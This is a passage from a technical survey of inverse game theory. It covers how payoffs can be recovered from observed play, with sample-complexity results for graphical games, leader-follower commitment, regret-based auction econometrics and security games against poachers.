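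The equilibrium set is enough for some purposes. In this example, any one senator's vote determines the other two in equilibrium, whichever graph is correct. Ghoshal and Honorio cite work by Irfan and Ortiz that used congressional voting records to find small groups of senators whose votes force everyone else's. But a lobbyist who wanted to change senator 3's mind couldn't work out from the equilibrium set whom to approach.

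The printed proofs establish a somewhat weaker result than the one in the table's last row. For linear influence games, the proof shows that the learned game keeps every true equilibrium, but not that it has no false ones. False equilibria could appear where a player would gain only slightly by deviating in the true game.

For polymatrix games, Ghoshal and Honorio's proof shows that every equilibrium of either the learned game or the true game is an ε-equilibrium of the other, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating from it. They state a stronger result, that the learned game's equilibria are exactly the true game's ε-equilibria, but the proof does not establish it. The proof also assumes that the regression has a unique best fit, which it does not, because adding the same amount to a player's payoffs for all actions leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fixing the redundant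 parameters at zero would make the best fit unique, provided the data are varied enough.

The error ε doesn't vanish with unlimited data, because logistic regression assumes a kind of noise that the data may not have. The paper's error bound would imply exact recovery if each player's best action always beat the alternatives by more than ε, whatever the others did. The sample bounds for both kinds of game also require the mismatch between the assumed and actual noise to be small. For linear influence games, it is small when equilibrium payoffs are high, equilibria are rare and the noise is spread evenly.

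In simulations, the polymatrix method needed fewer samples than the theorem suggests. Ghoshal and Honorio generated 40 random games for each combination of 7, 11 or 15 players and 1, 3 or 5 neighbours. The method usually recovered the exact equilibrium set once the number of samples passed a threshold that grew roughly with k², rather than the theorem's k⁴. Applied to US Supreme Court rulings, the method separated the liberal and conservative justices. The learned equilibria were unanimous votes and votes in which the two blocs opposed each other. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the justices' true payoffs, so they are a weaker test than the simulations.

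### Why the hard cases do not arise

The most important difference from Inverse-Game is that all the samples come from one game, so each new vote gives more evidence about the same graph and payoffs. In Inverse-Game, each new game adds another unknown graph.

The regressions also treat each player separately, so one senator's regression can select any neighbours regardless of what the others select. In the hardness proof, however, giving one player the edge takes it away from two others.

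Noise also helps, because a noisy record shows how a player responds to many combinations of the others' actions. The margin for linear influence games excludes players who are indifferent in an equilibrium, such as the players without an edge in the hardness proof. Since the aim is to recover the equilibrium set, the learner may return a wrong graph if it gives the same equilibria.

Sparsity keeps the number of samples low but doesn't explain why the computation is easy, since the graphs in the hardness proof have only one edge each. Having a single game isn't enough to explain it either. Ghoshal and Honorio report a result by Garg and Jaakkola that learning a polymatrix game is NP-hard under a different measure of fit, based on maximizing a margin, even if the graph must be a tree.

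The assumption about noise is strong for real legislatures. It requires each equilibrium to be more likely than any non-equilibrium, and a hundred senators can vote in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so no voting record could confirm it directly. The assumption of a single game is easier to question, because senators retire and alliances change. A longer record therefore provides more samples but makes it less likely that they all come from the same game.

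## What exact equilibrium play leaves undetermined

An observer who knows a game's structure can compute payoffs that fit the observed play in polynomial time, but no computation can supply information that the play doesn't contain, even if P equals NP. Even with unlimited data, the payoffs can be shifted and rescaled and still fit, and usually much else about them is undetermined too. Real data are also finite, so the observer has to estimate how people play before finding payoffs that fit.

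### Estimating all the payoffs that fit

An analyst can deal with the ambiguity by reporting every payoff table that fits instead of choosing one, and can narrow the set later, for example by assuming that the game is symmetric. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, by Annalisa Barbara and colleagues, works out how many observations are needed to estimate this set. Two players, each with n actions, play the same Nash equilibrium repeatedly, and the observer sees only their actions. The feasible payoff set contains every pair of payoff tables, with entries between −1 and 1, that would make the play an equilibrium.

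An estimate of the set has error at most ε if every member of the true set is within ε of some member of the estimate, and vice versa. The distance between two members is the largest difference between corresponding payoffs. The observer must achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For exact equilibria, no finite number of observations is always enough to determine the feasible payoffs. Suppose the column driver at the crossing always stops, and let D_S be the row driver's gain from Go over Stop when the other driver stops. If the row driver always goes, the feasible payoffs are those with D_S ≥ 0. If the row driver instead stops with some tiny probability π, the driver must be indifferent, because someone who strictly preferred to go would never stop, so the feasible payoffs are those with D_S = 0.

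However small π is, it turns the inequality into an equality. Payoffs of 1 for Go and −1 for Stop fit the driver who always goes, but the nearest payoffs that fit the other driver are 0 and 0, a distance of 1. To tell the drivers apart, the observer has to see a stop. The chance of seeing none in T encounters is (1 − π)^T, which falls to δ when

T = log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)).

With δ at 5%, this is about 3,000 encounters if π is one in a thousand and 3 million if π is one in a million. Barbara and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for every π, and the bound goes to infinity as π goes to zero.

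The mistake in this example is at least cautious. An observer who never sees the driver stop reports D_S ≥ 0, a set that is too large but still includes the true value of zero.

The example also shows that an observer who assumes exact equilibrium must treat even rare actions as optimal. If a driver stops at an empty crossing once in a million encounters, the driver was probably distracted, but the observer has to conclude that the driver doesn't care about getting across.

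Barbara and colleagues consider two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to assume that every action a player ever takes has probability at least π_min. The second is to require only an α-approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α on average by switching. The table gives the number of observations in each case, up to constant factors.

| | Every method needs | Enough |
|---|---|---|
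| Exact equilibrium, no limit on rare actions | No finite number always suffices | |
| Exact equilibrium, played actions have probability at least π_min | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² | The same, up to logarithmic factors |
| α-approximate equilibrium | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) + √n · log(1/δ) / (εα) |

In the second row, the first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players ever take, and the second is the number needed to estimate how often they take them. The total grows in proportion to n, although each payoff table has n² entries, because the data only have to determine the players' action probabilities.

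The observer can achieve these rates by counting how often each player takes each action and returning all the payoffs for which these frequencies are an equilibrium. Linear inequalities describe this set. Once the observer has seen every action that the players use, a small adjustment turns any payoff table that fits the true play into one that fits the observed frequencies. For the row player, the adjustment changes no entry by more than four times the total error in the column player's estimated probabilities.

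The method assumes that the players randomize independently, which helps a lot when data are limited. In the earlier log of 360 encounters, small sampling errors caused the linear program for correlated equilibria to return payoffs under which the row driver prefers to crash. An observer who assumes independence needs only the column driver's overall frequency of going, which was 60 in 360, or one in six. The row driver's feasible payoffs then satisfy D_G = −5 · D_S, which is the correct ratio. The same calculation for the column driver gives a ratio of −5.1, because the row driver went 59 times. The assumption would be badly wrong at a traffic light, and Barbara and colleagues leave correlated equilibria to future work.

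### What a tolerance buys

With a tolerance of α, rare actions no longer constrain payoffs so strongly. A driver who stops with probability π gives up π · D_S on average compared with always going, so the requirement is only that π · D_S ≤ α. If α is 0.2 and π is 0.05, D_S can be as high as 4. Payoffs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the occasional stop no longer rules out a strong preference for going. The lower limit on D_S is −0.21, compared with −0.2 for a driver who never stops.

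The observer needs more observations when the tolerance α is small. Suppose α is 0.1. A driver who stops 5% of the time could have any D_S up to 2, while one who stops 6.5% of the time could have a D_S of at most about 1.54, so the observer has to tell 5% from 6.5%. If α falls to 0.01, the frequencies become 0.5% and 0.65%, but the limits on D_S stay the same. The observer then needs the same relative accuracy for events that are ten times rarer, which takes about ten times as many observations. This is why the number of observations includes a factor of 1/α.

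A standard argument would give an upper bound with 1/α² instead. Barbara and colleagues improve on it by showing that the most important errors come from groups of actions with a total probability of at most α/2. The observed frequency of such rare actions varies little in absolute terms. Their upper bound matches the lower bound when ε is at most about 1/√n. The same rates hold for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the proof is harder because a single table must satisfy both players' conditions.

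The α-approximate set takes less data to estimate when α is larger, partly because a larger α constrains the payoffs less, which also makes the set less informative. A larger α can be sensible even when the players are in exact equilibrium, because their true payoffs also belong to this set and the observer can estimate it without assuming anything about rare actions.

### Learning from a follower's best responses

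Some observers can run experiments. For example, a leader in a leader–follower game who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can commit to different mixed strategies and watch how the follower responds. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) study how many tries the leader needs to find the best commitment when the follower always chooses a best response. They assume the follower is new each time or doesn't look ahead, and so has no reason to mislead the leader.

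They illustrate the value of commitment with this game, in which the leader picks the row and the leader's payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays U, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower then plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing U and D with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between L and R. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing R, the leader gets 3.5.

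A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs also doesn't know that the follower switches at one half. From each response, L or R, the leader learns only which side of the switching point the commitment was on. By halving the remaining interval each time, the leader can locate the switching point to within a thousandth in ten tries. In this game, that is enough to find the follower's payoffs up to shifts and scale. The follower gains from L when the leader plays U and loses from it when the leader plays D, and a switching point of one half means that the gain and the loss are equal.

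If R were worse than L for every commitment, the follower would never play R, and the leader would never learn how much worse it was. A follower who sometimes makes mistakes would occasionally play R, so noisy responses can be more informative.

With more actions, the leader's mixed strategies form a higher-dimensional shape, such as a triangle for three actions. The follower's payoffs divide it into convex regions with flat boundaries, one for each action that is ever a best response. The follower's response to a commitment shows which region the commitment is in. Letchford's algorithm first tries random commitments until it finds a point in each region. It then tries commitments where two regions might still overlap, and searches along lines to trace the missing boundary.

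For a leader with m actions and a follower with n, Letchford and colleagues prove that

O((1/V) · n log n + m n² L)

tries are enough with high probability. Here V is the smallest region's share of the total volume, and L is the number of bits needed to write down the solution exactly. The second term is modest. The first is the cost of hitting every region by chance, and it can be enormous if one of them is tiny. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, point out that 1/V can be exponential in both m and L.

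Their own algorithm replaces the random search with a systematic one. For each action the follower has played, it keeps the largest region that the known boundaries allow and tries the corners. If the follower plays the same action at every corner, that action must be a best response everywhere in between, because the true region is convex. If not, the leader has discovered another region. The number of tries is

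O(m n² L + E),

where E, the number of possible corners, is at most n times the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. This is polynomial if either player has a fixed number of actions, but exponential if both numbers grow together.

In the worst case, a leader with m actions must try at least 2^(cm) commitments to find one that works, for some constant c > 0, even with a randomized method. Peng and colleagues show this with a game in which one follower action is very valuable to the leader, but the follower plays it only if the leader spreads probability almost evenly over a secret half of the leader's actions. Every other feature of the game is public. The commitments that work for one secret half don't work for any other, so each try tests at most one possibility. With 40 leader actions, there are about 138 billion possible halves. Recovering the follower's payoffs would reveal the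 secret half, so it must be at least as hard in this game.

The only obstacle here is a lack of information. A leader who knew the payoffs could find the best commitment by solving one small linear program per follower action. Without the payoffs, even unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the leader still has to wait for the follower's answers. Wu and colleagues call this "statistical hardness", which is separate from NP-hardness.

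In security games the difficulty can instead be computational, since a defender may have all the necessary information and still be unable to use it quickly. The defender protects n targets, and the attacker's payoff from each target depends only on how likely the defender is to be protecting it. Peng and colleagues use this to replace the search through all the corners with a single well-chosen try. Their method needs O(n³L) tries, down from roughly n^6.5 · L in earlier work, but choosing the next try can take a lot of computing. When a single patrol can cover two targets, finding the best defence is NP-hard even with full knowledge of the payoffs.

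### Choosing among the payoffs that fit

Many applications need a single answer. Waugh and colleagues choose a prediction of behaviour first and derive payoffs from it. They assume that each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights w. Write σ̃ for the observed frequencies of joint actions, σ̂ for the prediction, and R(σ, w) for the most that any player could gain on average by deviating from σ. They require

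R(σ̂, w) ≤ R(σ̃, w) for every w.

The prediction therefore gives the players no more incentive to deviate than the observed play did, whatever their preferences. The observer can impose this condition without knowing w.

As written, the condition multiplies unknown weights by unknown probabilities, but it has an equivalent linear form. Let r_f(σ) be the list of average changes in the features when a player makes deviation f. For every f there must be non-negative numbers η_fg that sum to 1 and satisfy

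r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_fg · r_g(σ̃),

where the sum runs over all deviations g. The distributions σ̂ that meet these conditions make up the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. From this polytope, Waugh and colleagues pick the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ σ̂(a) log σ̂(a), which is the most spread-out prediction that the conditions allow. It has the form

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ λ_f · r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) is the change in the features when deviation f replaces joint action a. Each λ_f is a list of feature weights, and a weighted average of these lists serves as the estimate of w.

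Here the entropy is measured over behaviour, whereas Kuleshov and Schrijvers proposed measuring it over the payoff parameters. Barbara and colleagues blur this distinction by describing the polytope as a set of payoff functions, although its points are distributions over joint actions.

In a simulation with seven drivers and four routes, Waugh and colleagues found that the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Simply counting outcomes took about 10,000 observations to overtake it in accuracy. The method also predicted behaviour after a new highway opened, which counting can't do. Different weights can lead to the same prediction, so the method's success with so little data doesn't mean it found the right weights.

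Cui and colleagues choose payoffs directly. From the cone of parameters that fit, they select the incenter, the direction that makes the largest possible angle with the nearest boundary. If the data give inequalities of the form c · ϑ ≥ 0 for the parameters ϑ, the observer can find the incenter by solving

minimize ‖ϑ‖ subject to c · ϑ ≥ ‖c‖ for every c.

The argument for the incenter is robustness. When small changes in the data move the cone's boundaries, the incenter is the direction least likely to end up outside the cone.

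The payoffs most robust to the data need not be close to the true ones. In the crossing example, the incenter changes with the traffic light even though the driver's preferences stay the same. For the ordinary light, the incenter runs down the middle of the quarter-plane of payoffs that fit, with D_G = −D_S, so the loss from a crash equals the gain from a clear crossing. If the light also shows red to both drivers a third of the time, the incenter moves to D_G = −2.4 · D_S. If it shows red to both five-sevenths of the time, the incenter moves to D_G = −10.1 · D_S, overshooting the true ratio of −5.

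The incenter also requires the cone to have an interior. In the equilibrium where each driver goes one time in six, the payoffs that fit lie on a line, so there is no interior to be in the middle of. For such cases, and for data that no parameters fit exactly, Cui and colleagues replace the strict inequalities with a loss that penalizes violations:

ℓ(ϑ) = max over x of [ϑ · g(x) + ‖g(x)‖].

Here g(x) lists the first-order changes in the payoff features when the players move from the observed actions toward x. The observer minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters. This version works with continuous actions, which give infinitely many inequalities to check.

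They tested the method on simulated equilibria, with 50 randomly generated games for each of two kinds of competition between firms and 500 training observations per game. In price competition between two firms, the average distance between the estimated and true parameters, after normalization, was 0.663, against 0.979 for the best alternative. In quantity competition among three firms, it was 0.562 against 1.089. These figures come from a version that also assumes a monotonicity property of the true game, so the improvement isn't due to the incenter alone, although the version without that assumption also beat the alternatives. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.663 is an angle of about 39 degrees. That is a large error for estimates from 500 exact equilibria, and it suggests that the data left much about the parameters undetermined.

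They also used a road network with 24 junctions and 76 links, based on the city of Sioux Falls. The only comparison there was with random parameters, because the other methods couldn't handle a network that large.

### Minimizing the gains from deviating

Goktas and colleagues turn the search for payoffs into a contest. One side chooses parameters θ to make the observed play x̂ look stable, and the other chooses deviations y to show that it isn't:

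min over θ, max over y of Σ [u_i(y_i, x̂_−i; θ) − u_i(x̂; θ)].

The sum runs over the players, and x̂_−i is what the players other than i did. If any parameters make x̂ a Nash equilibrium, the solutions for θ are exactly those parameters. The two sides can improve their choices in small alternating steps. Finding parameters under which no player can gain more than ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, provided that payoffs are smooth and concave in each player's own strategy and that the gains are convex in θ.

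The contest has no rule for choosing among the solutions, so the answer is whichever one the algorithm's steps lead to. Goktas and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets, trying to recover buyers' tastes and budgets. Where buyers' payoffs were linear in the goods they bought, the method recovered the true budgets in all 500 markets when only the budgets were unknown. When tastes were unknown as well, it recovered the true values in only 12% of markets. The players' total gain from deviating still averaged just 0.012, so the recovered payoffs explained the play almost perfectly even though they were usually wrong.

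Wrong payoffs can still be good enough for forecasting. An extended version of the method predicted Spanish electricity prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting technique.

For a fixed θ, each player's best deviation in the contest is a separate problem, so the inner maximum is equal to

ℓ_sub(θ) = Σ max over x_i of [u_i(x_i, x̂_−i; θ) − u_i(x̂; θ)].

This is the suboptimality loss that Feik and colleagues average over many observations made under different conditions. They assume that payoffs are linear in θ and exclude the trivial solution θ = 0 by restricting the parameters, for example to non-negative numbers that sum to 1.

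A low loss doesn't automatically mean good predictions, because play can be far from an equilibrium even when nobody has much to gain by switching. Feik and colleagues prove that

(μ − c/2) · ℓ_pred ≤ ℓ_sub ≤ ℓ_VI.

Here ℓ_pred is the squared distance from the observed play to the nearest equilibrium under θ. The constant μ measures how strongly the game as a whole pulls players back toward equilibrium, and c limits how fast a player's marginal payoff changes with the player's own action. If μ is larger than c/2, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error. The upper bound, ℓ_VI, is the loss from the older variational-inequality approach, which extrapolates each player's gains from the slope of the payoff at the observed action.

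The test with competing firms, mentioned earlier, had 20 firms and seven markets. In each of 50 random games, both methods estimated payoffs from 20 equilibria, with varying amounts of noise added. Without noise, both predicted new equilibria almost perfectly. The older method's errors rose sharply once the noise reached about 5% of the equilibrium quantities. With noisy data, more observations made the older method worse. It could reduce its loss by flattening the estimated payoffs until a firm's choice barely affected its payoff, which is a milder form of the trivial solution.

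The suboptimality loss is no longer more tolerant of noise in the games covered by Kuleshov and Schrijvers's theorem. Players in these games choose probabilities over a finite list of actions, so each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities. The slope then gives the exact gain from any deviation, so ℓ_sub and ℓ_VI are equal, as Feik and colleagues show for all payoffs of this kind.

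### Regret instead of equilibrium

People who are still learning a game may not be near any equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that a player does about as well over time as the best fixed action would have done in hindsight. A player has regret of at most ε if, for every fixed action b,

(1/T) Σ u_i(b_t, s_t) ≥ (1/T) Σ u_i(b, s_t) − ε,

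where b_t is what the player did in round t and s_t is what the others did. Adding up a correlated equilibrium's inequalities over all the recommendations gives this condition with ε = 0, so it is a weaker assumption and generally rules out fewer payoffs.

They apply it to advertisers who bid for space next to search results and pay when someone clicks. The only unknown is v, the value of a click to the advertiser. Let ΔP(b) be the average change in clicks if the advertiser had always bid b, and ΔC(b) the average change in cost. The condition becomes

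v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε for every b.

Suppose a fixed higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for an extra $12, and a fixed lower bid would have lost 10 clicks a day and saved $8. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $0.80 and $1.20 to them. Allowing regret of $1 a day widens the range to between $0.70 and $1.30. We can express these values in dollars because we know the payments in dollars, whereas play alone doesn't determine the scale.

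The analyst doesn't know how much regret to allow, so Nekipelov and colleagues estimate the set of all pairs (v, ε) that fit the data. The set is convex, and under mild conditions the error in estimating it from N auctions shrinks at the rate (log N / N)^(1/3). Methods that assume a Nash equilibrium achieve N^(−1/3) under similar conditions, so dropping that assumption requires very little extra data.

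The analyst can get a single value by choosing the one that implies the least regret. If the higher bid in the example had cost only $8 more and the lower bid had saved $12, every value would imply some regret. The smallest possible regret would be $2 a day, at a value of $1 per click. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents this point of minimum regret for auctions in general. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) also minimizes total regret, whereas Nekipelov and colleagues minimize regret relative to the value, which can give a different answer. Both methods assume that bidders have learned well. If a bidder is still experimenting, the regret at their true value may be far from the minimum.

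Nekipelov and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's search auction data that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below what a click was worth to them. Each advertiser had some listings with almost no regret, as if the bids were best responses. A larger share of listings had regret well above zero, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning. An analyst who assumed equilibrium for every listing would have treated bids made while experimenting as evidence of settled preferences.

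## Learning a follower's payoffs from noisy responses

An observer who assumes exact equilibrium play must treat even a rare mistake as a sign of indifference. If the observer instead assumes that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, the observer can learn about their payoffs from how rare the mistake is. For example, a driver who almost never stops at an empty crossing probably has a strong preference for going.

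### From frequencies to payoff differences

Suppose a leader has m actions and a follower has n. The leader commits to playing each action i with probability x_i, and the follower sees these probabilities before responding. The follower's payoffs form a table V with a row for each leader action and a column V_j for each follower action j, so the follower's expected payoff from j is xᵀV_j.

The usual model of an error-prone follower is the logit quantal response, in which the follower plays j with probability

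y_j = exp(λ xᵀV_j) / Σ_k exp(λ xᵀV_k).

The rationality parameter λ measures how strongly the follower's choices depend on payoffs. At λ = 0 the follower chooses at random, and as λ goes to infinity the probability that the follower plays a best response approaches 1. The same formula describes a follower who misjudges each action's payoff by a random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and then picks the action that seems best.

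The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another. Taking logarithms gives

log(y_j / y_k) = λ xᵀ(V_j − V_k).

An observer who knows λ and x can therefore compute the difference in expected payoff between any two actions from how often the follower plays them. An exact best response shows only which action is better. In Roughgarden's table, a driver gains 1 by going when the way is clear. If λ were 13.8, that driver would stop once in a million encounters, while a driver who gained only 0.5 would stop about once in a thousand.

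Constant payoffs no longer fit all behaviour, because they imply that the follower plays all actions equally often. Adding the same amount to a whole row of V still has no effect on behaviour. The formula contains only the product of λ and the payoffs, so doubling every payoff and halving λ also gives the same behaviour. An observer can therefore learn the scale of the payoffs only by assuming a value for λ.

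Wu and colleagues use this game to show why noisy responses are useful. The leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | j₁ | j₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **i₁** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **i₂** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays j₂, so the leader should play i₂ and get 1.1. With λ = 8, however, the follower plays j₁ about 31% of the time, because its payoff is only 0.1 lower. The leader then earns 31.6 on average from i₁ and −29.9 from i₂. Someone who had seen only exact best responses would know that j₁ is worse for the follower, but not that the gap is small enough to matter. With noisy responses, the leader can compute the follower's payoff difference between j₁ and j₂ as log(0.31/0.69)/8 = −0.1.

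In this game, the follower's payoffs are the same in both rows, so the leader's commitment doesn't affect the follower's response. The leader should therefore always play i₁, unless λ is above about 69, in which case i₂ is better. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the leader put some probability on i₁.

### Predicting where poachers will strike

Much of the early work on noisy followers concerns security games. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) gave the first theoretical analysis of how much data a defender needs to learn the behaviour of an attacker who isn't perfectly rational. In its main model, the attacker chooses target i with probability proportional to exp(w·x_i + c_i), where x_i is the probability that the defender protects target i, c_i is the target's appeal, and w is the weight the attacker gives to protection. The weight w is the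 same for all targets.

The defender in this model doesn't choose the data. Each observation pairs a defender strategy with the target attacked, and all observations come from the same unknown distribution. The defender wants a model that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on new data of the same kind is within α of the best possible for a model of this form. The error is measured by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target that was actually attacked. For T targets, a sufficient number of observations is

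O((1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + T log(T/α))).

Sinha and colleagues also consider attackers whose behaviour can depend on the patrols in almost any way, as long as it doesn't change too abruptly. The term T log(T/α) then becomes T^(T+1)/α^T. With eight targets and α = 0.5, the term grows from about 22 to about 34 billion, ignoring constants.

A model can meet the PAC standard and still be of little use for planning. If the defender has always patrolled the same way, a model that predicts attacks under those patrols meets the standard, however wrong it is about other patrols. To bound the defender's loss, Sinha and colleagues have to assume that the data include strategies close to the best one and strategies close to the one the defender ends up choosing. They use this requirement to explain why models that predicted attacks well had sometimes led to poor patrol plans.

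They tested both kinds of model on records of 655 attacks by poachers in 2012 across 2,423 one-square-kilometre cells of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The flexible model predicted the number of attacks per cell better than the logit model with linear payoffs. The simpler model did better in an online experiment, where volunteers made about 40 attacks against each of 16 defender strategies. The difference could be because the experiment had less data or because real poachers behave in more complicated ways than the volunteers.

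### Three strategies are enough

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, prove a guarantee that covers every defender strategy, including ones the defender has never tried. They let the attacker's sensitivity to protection differ between targets, so the payoff from target t is

u_t(p_t) = w_t · p_t + c_t,

where p_t is the probability that the defender protects it. They absorb λ into the payoffs, so the attacker chooses t with probability proportional to exp(u_t(p_t)).

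Counting equations shows why three strategies are needed. With n targets there are 2n unknowns, but adding the same number to every constant c_t doesn't change the attack probabilities, so one c_t can be set to zero, which leaves 2n − 1. Each defender strategy gives n − 1 independent log-ratios of attack probabilities, each of which is a linear equation in the unknowns. Two strategies give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few, while three give enough. If all targets shared one weight w, as in the model of Sinha and colleagues, two strategies would usually suffice.

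The three strategies have to differ. Each target's protection must change by at least ν between any two of them. There is also a less obvious condition, which is easiest to see by plotting the protection of target t against that of the reference target n. The three strategies give three points, and these must form a triangle rather than a line. Write κ for a lower bound on twice the triangle's area, and ρ for the smallest probability with which the attacker chooses any target. Then about

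log(n/δ) / (ρ ε² ν² κ²)

attacks under each strategy are enough to learn every u_t to within ε, up to constant factors and shifts.

The triangle condition fails if there are two targets and the defender always uses one full patrol, because any increase in one target's protection reduces the other's by the same amount. The attacks would determine only the sum of the two weights, but that would be enough to predict attacks as long as the defender kept using the full patrol.

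If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, planning against the learned model of the attacker gives the defender at most 8ε less than planning with the true payoffs. The defender can also learn from strategies that already seem good. Methods designed for exact best responses may have to try very bad strategies, because an attacker who always best-responds reveals nothing about a target until that target is the best one to attack. A noisy attacker chooses each target some of the time, so every defender strategy gives information about all the targets.

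The two papers appear to give conflicting practical advice. Sinha and colleagues recommend collecting attacks against many different strategies, while Haghtalab and colleagues suggest dividing historical data into a few strategies with many attacks on each. The second approach relies on payoffs being linear in protection, which lets the defender extrapolate from three strategies to all the others. If payoffs are polynomials of degree d, the proof uses 2d + 1 strategies and requires some targets to have exactly the same protection in several of them, which is unlikely in historical data.

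In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the predicted attack probabilities were within about 0.02 of the true ones with more than 2,000 attacks per strategy. Data on this scale is attainable, since rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. Haghtalab and colleagues also used data from human subjects who faced five defender strategies in each game. In 26 of 30 games, learning from the three most different strategies gave better predictions than learning from the three most similar ones. Real patrol data are harder to use because rangers record where they went, not the probabilities behind their choices. One workaround is to treat all the patrols in a season as draws from a single strategy.

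### Recovering a whole payoff table

Wu and colleagues go beyond security games and allow any m × n table of follower payoffs between 0 and 1, though the structure is still known.

Row shifts are invisible, so there are m(n − 1) differences to find. Each commitment gives n − 1 log-ratios, which means that the leader needs at least m commitments. Wu and colleagues prove that m are also enough if the leader sees the follower's exact probabilities and the commitments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. The leader solves

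minimize Σ_t [log Σ_j exp(z_j(t)) − y(t) · z(t)], subject to z(t) = λ x(t)ᵀV,

where x(t) is the commitment in round t and y(t) is the follower's response. This is a convex problem, the same one that statisticians solve in multinomial logistic regression. At the minimum, z_j(t) equals log y_j(t) plus a constant for each round. The leader can then solve the linear equations for V, and the unknown constants only shift its rows.

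With exact best responses, by contrast, the number of commitments can grow exponentially. In the earlier game, where the secret was which half of the leader's 40 actions had been chosen, a leader who saw a noisy follower's exact response probabilities could find that half by trying each action once.

A real leader usually sees one action per round and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Wu and colleagues measure the resulting error with the logit distance,

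Φ(V, Ṽ) = (1/mn) Σ_i min_z Σ_j |V_ij − Ṽ_ij − z|,

which is the average error per cell after choosing the best shift z for each row. They show that the leader can bring this distance down to ε/λ with probability at least 1 − δ by observing

Θ(m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²))

responses. Here ρ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the follower plays any action in response to the commitments tried.

The rarest action determines how many rounds the leader needs, because the leader has to see it often enough to estimate its frequency. Estimating a probability to within a factor of about 1 ± ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of the action, and so about 1/(ρε²) rounds. Taking logarithms turns this relative error into an additive error of about ε, and dividing by λ gives the error in payoffs. In the game with the dominated action, the estimate of the 0.1 gap would typically have an error of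 about 0.027 after 100 responses to one row, and about 0.0027 after 10,000.

The symbol Θ means that this number of responses is both enough and necessary, but the printed proof fully supports only the claim that it is enough. The lower bound is for estimating every probability in a distribution to within a given factor. A small average error is easier to achieve, because the leader can still be badly wrong about one rare action.

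### From payoffs to a good commitment

The leader usually wants to learn the follower's payoffs to choose a better commitment, and small errors can substantially reduce the leader's own payoff if the follower always plays a best response. In the game from Letchford and colleagues, the best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. A slight misjudgement of the follower's payoffs could lead the follower to choose L and cut the leader's payoff from 3.5 to 1.5.

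Wu and colleagues deal with this by requiring a large enough inducibility gap,

σ(V) = min over j, max over x, min over k ≠ j of xᵀ(V_j − V_k).

For each follower action j, the leader looks for the commitment that makes j better than every alternative by the largest margin. The gap is the smallest of these margins. Given an estimate Ṽ, the leader computes the best commitment for the estimated game and mixes in a little of the commitment that most favours the intended response. If the logit distance is at most ε/(mn) and σ(Ṽ) is greater than 5ε, this costs the leader at most

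6ε / (σ(Ṽ) − 2ε)

compared with the best commitment in the true game, where the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is at most about 0.21.

The distance condition limits the sum of the errors over the whole table to ε, but the proof only needs each individual error to be at most ε, and the method for estimating the table already bounds the error in every cell. The gap requirement is more restrictive, since it excludes the game that motivates the paper, where j₁ is always worse than j₂ by 0.1 and the gap is therefore −0.1.

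The guarantee applies to an exact follower, not the noisy one who produced the data. For a noisy follower, the argument that Haghtalab and colleagues use in security games also works. It needs no inducibility gap, because the follower's behaviour changes smoothly with the payoffs. If each payoff is off by at most η after shifting, each predicted probability is off by a factor of at most exp(2λη).

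### PURE and PURE-Exp

In Wu and colleagues' PURE algorithm, the leader plays each of its m actions in turn, without mixing, and counts the follower's responses. The convex program then has a simple solution: each row of the estimated table contains the logarithms of the follower's response frequencies, divided by λ. With mixed commitments, the leader would have to separate the rows, which can greatly magnify errors if the commitments are similar. Unmixed actions are also easier for a follower to perceive correctly, and a shopping platform or policymaker may be unable to change its prices or rules often.

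The program has no finite solution if the follower hasn't yet played some action, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Restricting the estimated payoffs to the range from 0 to 1 would be a simple fix.

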